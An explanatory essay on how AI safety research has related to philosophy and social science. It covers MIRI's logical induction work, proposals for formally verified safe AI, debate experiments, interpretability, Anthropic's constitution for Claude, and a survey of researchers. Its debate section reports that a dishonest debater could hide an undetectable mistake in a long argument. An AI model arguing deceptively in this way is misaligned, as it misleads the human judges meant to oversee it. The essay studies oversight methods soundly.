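AI safety researchers try to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including future systems that might pursue goals nobody wanted them to have. They need to know what counts as harm, what people value and when to trust a machine's reasoning, and many of their answers are hard to check. Philosophers and social scientists studied such questions long before language models existed, but one of AI safety's founding groups set out to work mostly without them.

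### "A diseased discipline"

Many early ideas about AI safety appeared on LessWrong, an online forum started by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director later that year, published two posts about philosophy on LessWrong.

Muehlhauser's *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (2011) was fairly friendly to philosophy. He told Less Wrong readers that many of their views belonged to a movement going back to W. V. Quine, a Harvard philosopher who thought good philosophy was continuous with science. Eight days later, in *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011), he wrote that for cutting-edge problems "mainstream philosophy is one of the last places you should look", and he thought he could safely skip 95% of it.

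One of his reasons, which Agre's colleagues could also have given, was that AI keeps people honest because "you can't write confused concepts or non-natural hypotheses in a programming language". But people do write confused concepts in programming languages. McDermott's researcher did so by calling a loop UNDERSTAND, and the program still ran.

In other ways Muehlhauser was more moderate than the people Agre remembered. He ranked behavioural economics, a social science, well above philosophy, but he admitted that many important problems are philosophical. He found analytic philosophers clearer than continental ones, and his main complaint about the analytic philosophers was that they relied on intuitions without studying how the brain produces them. A philosopher could answer that complaint, which is about evidence, without formalising anything.

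In reply to the friendlier post, Yudkowsky wrote that LessWrong was not a branch of mainstream philosophy. He had worked out his positions on his own when he needed them for AI, and only then looked for the nearest philosophical equivalent. He thought some ideas were easier to reinvent than to look up and modify.

Another reader doubted that this had worked so well. Yudkowsky had written elsewhere that someone looking at a green cup really sees an image in the visual cortex. The reader objected that you see the cup itself, which is ceramic and on the table, unlike anything in your head. If you really saw a picture in your brain, somebody in there would have to be looking at it. Daniel Dennett had criticised this way of talking years before. Reinventing a simple idea takes little effort, but someone who does so may also repeat mistakes that others have already found.

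A professional philosopher who joined both discussions was more sympathetic, writing that working in isolation leads to mistakes and reinventions but also to new ideas. The philosopher had sent Yudkowsky's long paper on decision theory to five of the world's leading experts. Those who answered had not grasped its main idea, which the philosopher took as a sign that the paper wasn't clear enough. Muehlhauser wanted Yudkowsky's ideas rewritten in standard academic form for much the same reason.

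### From philosophy to mathematics

Under Muehlhauser, MIRI tried to turn philosophical questions about intelligent agents into mathematics. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) used the study of causes as its model. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how we learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software to do this.

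A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler on a timer are unrelated, but each goes with wet grass. If you look only at mornings when the grass is wet, the two become related, because if it didn't rain, the sprinkler probably ran. This pattern is what you would expect if rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass. It isn't what you would expect if wet grass caused the other two, since they would then tend to occur together overall. (The inference assumes, among other things, that the data leave out no hidden common cause.)

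MIRI warned that people are "much less skilled at turning philosophy into math, without leaving anything out". Its example was Solomonoff induction, a rule for predicting a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it and giving more weight to shorter ones. Some sophisticated thinkers had said that this rule completely solved the problem of learning from experience, but MIRI thought they were wrong for subtle reasons. It feared that a similar mistake could be fatal when someone builds an AI that improves itself. MIRI's position is much more careful than the attitude Agre described, because MIRI saw the step from words to symbols as the dangerous part.

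### How sure should you be of an unproved theorem?

One of MIRI's best results began with an informal question. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed but very large number. This seems to be evidence for the conjecture, but how much?

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain why ordinary probability theory can't represent the uncertainty of someone who hasn't finished reasoning. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Because this is a mathematical truth, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who follows the theory must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it.

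They replaced consistency with a weaker requirement, which they described as a stock market. On each day, every mathematical sentence has a price between $0 and $1, which is the reasoner's probability for it. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a rule for buying and selling at each day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The market is a "logical inductor" if no trader that a computer can run reasonably fast exploits it. ("Reasonably fast" means in polynomial time, so that the computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

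Suppose a market covers an endless series of new programs that take a long time to run, and for each one, "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" are both priced at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20. A program can't have both outputs, so the trader will eventually owe at most $1 and make at least 20 cents. Until the theorem prover rules out one of the outputs, the trader could owe $2 on paper, a loss of 80 cents. But by waiting for each bet to be settled before making the next, the trader never risks more than 80 cents and can win without limit. A logical inductor can't keep making this mistake, so its prices must come to reflect that the two claims exclude each other, often long before anyone has run the programs.

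Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist, that a computer can in principle run one, and that a logical inductor's probabilities converge to consistent values. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. It can also handle the sentence "the inductor's probability for this sentence today is below 50%". Its probabilities act as prices for bets, so a price clearly below 50% would make the sentence true and worth buying, while a price clearly above would make it false and worth selling. The price ends up extremely close to 50%, and no fast method can predict which side it falls on.

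In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve features that people had wanted in a good reasoner. They designed their criterion to meet only two of them, that a computer can do the reasoning and that no fast trader can exploit it, and the other ten followed from it. By Carnap's standard for replacing a vague concept with an exact one, the criterion is very fruitful.

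Formalising also exposed a difficulty that was hard to see in words. According to MIRI's *New paper: "Logical induction"* (2016), its researchers wanted a reasoner to notice both logical patterns, such as two outputs being mutually exclusive, and statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of π's digits. Simple methods could achieve either, but they seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant found the logical induction criterion while trying to achieve both at once.

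### What logical induction left out

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, it has no method for choosing what to reason about, and it may take an enormously long time to perform well.

"Logical Induction" also doesn't answer the question of how probable the twin prime conjecture was after Zhang's proof. The paper proves that if you change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, the result is still a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore have given the conjecture a probability of 1% or 99% on the day after the proof. The paper answers an exact and important question about how a reasoner's beliefs should develop in the long run, but a mathematician wants to know what to believe this week.

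The result is poor evidence that researchers can ignore philosophers. The market is based on a weakened version of an argument by Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, a statistician, that a bookmaker can take money from anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells with calling for such a weakening, and describe this weakening as the cornerstone of their approach. As with defeasible reasoning, philosophers had a sound idea and researchers in a more technical field worked out the mathematics, but this time the researchers had read the philosophers.

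MIRI hoped that logical induction would help with AI safety. If a person makes a losing move at chess, an AI that is learning what they want shouldn't conclude that they wanted to lose. It needs a model of someone who knows the rules but hasn't worked out all the consequences, and logical induction provides an idealised one.

This was not MIRI's main work for long. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI shifted its main effort in 2017 to a programme with much more engineering, and later judged that this programme had "largely failed". In 2023 it made policy and communications its priority. Garrabrant's team continued on a small scale until June 2024, when it parted ways with the institute. MIRI explained in its newsletter that AI had advanced so quickly that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. By the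 end of that year MIRI (2024) thought human extinction extremely likely unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research, and was concentrating on warning policymakers and the public.

Yudkowsky and Soares were giving up on finishing the work on schedule. That doesn't show that the questions were too vague for mathematics or that the mathematics was wrong, and members of the team planned to continue as independent researchers. The institute had hoped to replace philosophical argument with proof, but it now relied mostly on persuading people in ordinary language.

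### Proving that a system is safe

Other researchers still hope for mathematical guarantees. In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a general approach with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
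- a verifier, which provides a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee might be that, according to the world model, the chance of breaking the specification is less than one in a million. This is much stronger than a good test score, because a proof can cover situations nobody thought to test.

Suppose engineers want to guarantee that a hospital robot is safe, so they specify that it must never bump into anyone. A robot that stays in its cupboard satisfies this rule, so they add that it must deliver medicine within ten minutes. Now it may block a corridor while nurses are rushing a patient to surgery, so they add another rule. Each rule can be exact, but the verifier can't check whether the engineers have listed everything that matters. Reiter's lists of actions had the same weakness, as did the true but empty statement that Coretto's proof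 assistant accepted.

If the engineers try to avoid the list by specifying that the robot must not cause harm, they need a definition of harm. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life injures the patient, but philosophers have long argued about whether such an injury counts as harm. They have also argued about whether someone causes harm by not helping when they easily could have. Whoever writes the specification has to decide what counts as harm, and the verifier will enforce whatever they choose.

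Andrew Dickson argues in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the world only to the extent that the model of the world behind it is accurate. He adds that nobody has an accurate enough model of most things an advanced AI could affect.

Supporters can reply that the approach doesn't have to work for everything. Engineers may already know which states of a power grid or an insulin pump are dangerous, and a guarantee that a controller avoids them would be valuable even if it left out the rest of ethics. AI systems have also become far better at producing proofs since 2024, which should make verification easier, although it hasn't made it easier to agree on what harm is.

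### Studying the people in the system

Some safety researchers have moved towards the fields that MIRI's founders hoped to bypass. In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued that any method for teaching AI what people want depends on how real people answer questions. People are biased, get tired and hold inconsistent views, and machine learning researchers have little training in studying these problems.

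Irving and Askell's main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question too hard for a human judge, and the judge picks the winner. Irving had earlier proposed this method and argued mathematically that, under ideal conditions, it lets a judge decide much harder questions than the judge could alone. But debate helps only if honest arguments tend to win when real people are judging. AI systems in 2019 were too weak to debate most subjects, so Irving and Askell suggested having people play every part and asking social scientists to design the experiments.

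In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that, in experiments with people, a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that the honest debater couldn't locate, though the ideal debaters in the mathematical argument would have found it. The honest debater could say only that something must be wrong, and the judge had no good way to tell who was right.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Reading comprehension is a fairly easy case, since the debaters can quote the story. Whether debate works for a given kind of question and judge depends partly on how people respond to it, so researchers have to run experiments to find out.

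### Philosophers in the laboratory

Philosophers have also become involved in mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal activity. In "Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy" (2025), Iwan Williams, Ninell Oldenburg and colleagues argue that researchers should treat philosophers as ongoing partners who help clarify concepts and improve methods, rather than consult them afterwards.

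One such concept is representation. Suppose a small program can tell from a network's activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a network represents such a fact. The activity must carry the information, the network must use it, and it must be possible for the activity to be wrong.

The small program tests only the first condition. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can change the activity from "singular" to "plural" and see whether the network writes "the key are" instead of "the key is". To test the last condition, they can look for sentences where the activity indicates "plural" but the subject is singular, and check whether the network wrongly uses a plural verb.

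Researchers were already altering networks in this way before Harding wrote, so they didn't need a philosopher to invent the experiment. Her conditions explain why the experiment is needed and what would still be missing without it. They also show that philosophy can be exact enough to test without equations.

AI companies now employ philosophers too. Iason Gabriel, a moral and political philosopher, works at Google DeepMind on what it would mean for AI to fit the values of people who disagree. Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, moved to Anthropic and leads its work on the character of its language model, Claude. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, joined her there. We can't tell from a few appointments what most engineers think of philosophy, and a company may benefit from the respectability a philosopher brings, but Askell's work directly affects the product.

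### A constitution in prose

In January 2026 Anthropic published a long document that it calls Claude's constitution, with Askell as its main author. An earlier version, from 2023, was a list of short principles taken from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The new one mostly explains, in ordinary prose, how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Anthropic uses it in training, for example to produce texts that the model learns from.

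Claude's constitution has some firm rules, such as never helping anyone to make weapons capable of mass casualties, but Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules. This is because rules don't anticipate every situation, and a model trained to follow a bad rule may learn something broader than intended. For example, if Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. Anthropic thinks firm rules make sense when mistakes would be extremely serious, or when people would otherwise have a strong incentive to argue the model out of its position.

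Anthropic also declined to define its ethical terms. The document says that words like "good" and "wise" mean whatever they normally mean. Agre's colleagues would have been very surprised to read this in a technical document. They formalised ideas partly because a programmer couldn't build anything from a vague one. A language model has learned from vast amounts of text how people use such words, so its developers can use them in training without defining them first.

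The drawback is that nobody can prove that a model meets a standard of wisdom in the way one can prove that a program meets a mathematical specification. If Claude gives a frightened patient a blunt answer, two people who know the constitution well may disagree about whether it was honest or unkind. Anthropic can test how the model behaves, but the tests need scoring rules, and someone then has to show that a high score means good judgement. The hospital engineers' exact specification may leave out something important. Anthropic's prose leaves out less, but it is harder to tell whether the model follows it.

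### What safety researchers think of research with people

The best recent evidence about attitudes comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The survey covered 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (who study AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 in governance and 10 in "normative" work, such as ethics. The questions were about research that collects data directly from people, through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork.

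All the groups valued such research more than they practised it. Sociotechnical researchers did more of it, and wanted to do more of it, than technical or governance researchers. Respondents preferred studies in real settings to laboratory studies, but showed no significant preference for quantitative methods over qualitative ones such as interviews. This is some evidence against the view that safety researchers respect only quantitative work.

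Bo and colleagues also described four risks, including the loss of human skills and human extinction, and asked researchers how useful various methods would be for each. Some methods involved people, such as testing a remedy with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. Sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher than the others. The gap was significantly smaller for technical researchers (β = −0.32, p = .017) and smaller, but not significantly so, for governance researchers (β = −0.24, p = .084).

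So technical researchers still favoured methods involving people by about 0.74 − 0.32 = 0.42 points. This seems to apply to serious, current risks, because the preference shrank by 0.38 for low risks and by 0.33 for future ones. Subtracting both amounts for a low, future risk gives −0.29 for technical researchers, a slight preference for methods without people, and 0.03 for sociotechnical researchers, which is almost neutral. Bo and colleagues describe technical researchers as undervaluing research with people, but from these results we can conclude only that they value it less than sociotechnical researchers do, not which group is right.

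Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. The survey asked what had kept people from doing research with human participants, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4:

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
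| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Lack of time was the biggest barrier overall, at 2.6. Technical researchers were no more likely than sociotechnical ones to be held back by doubts about whether the research was useful. But they were much less sure how to do it, which suggests unfamiliarity more than contempt.

The interviews contain some good reasons for caution. One governance researcher called existing experiments on how people work with AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and a researcher who does normative work questioned how studies measure trust. Companies update their models so often that a study may be out of date before it is finished. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. A third had to recruit participants several times because of scammers.

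Other remarks are closer to prejudice. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence was perhaps easier to manipulate than numbers. Others mentioned the "messiness" of data from people, or its lack of prestige. A doctoral student said their adviser just wanted to improve on benchmarks, and that they were fitting in other interests while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate. Another student, in a theoretical group, avoided studies with people for fear that colleagues would dismiss such work as "woman" research. One interviewee thought AI safety researchers also looked down on traditional academia.

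Bo and colleagues don't want every project to include participants. They warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a study look valid without designing it properly. A badly designed interview study can make a claim look better supported than it is, just as an unnecessary theorem can.

Most respondents came from a conference that welcomes several disciplines or from the researchers' own networks. About 71% worked in universities, over 90% were in North America or Europe, and people in industry were underrepresented relative to their influence. Those who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in research with people, which everyone on the research team does. Bo and colleagues think the real differences between groups are larger, because the strongest sceptics probably stayed away. This is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. The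 survey also can't establish how safety researchers regard philosophy, because Bo and colleagues didn't ask them about it and the normative group was too small to include in the statistical comparisons.
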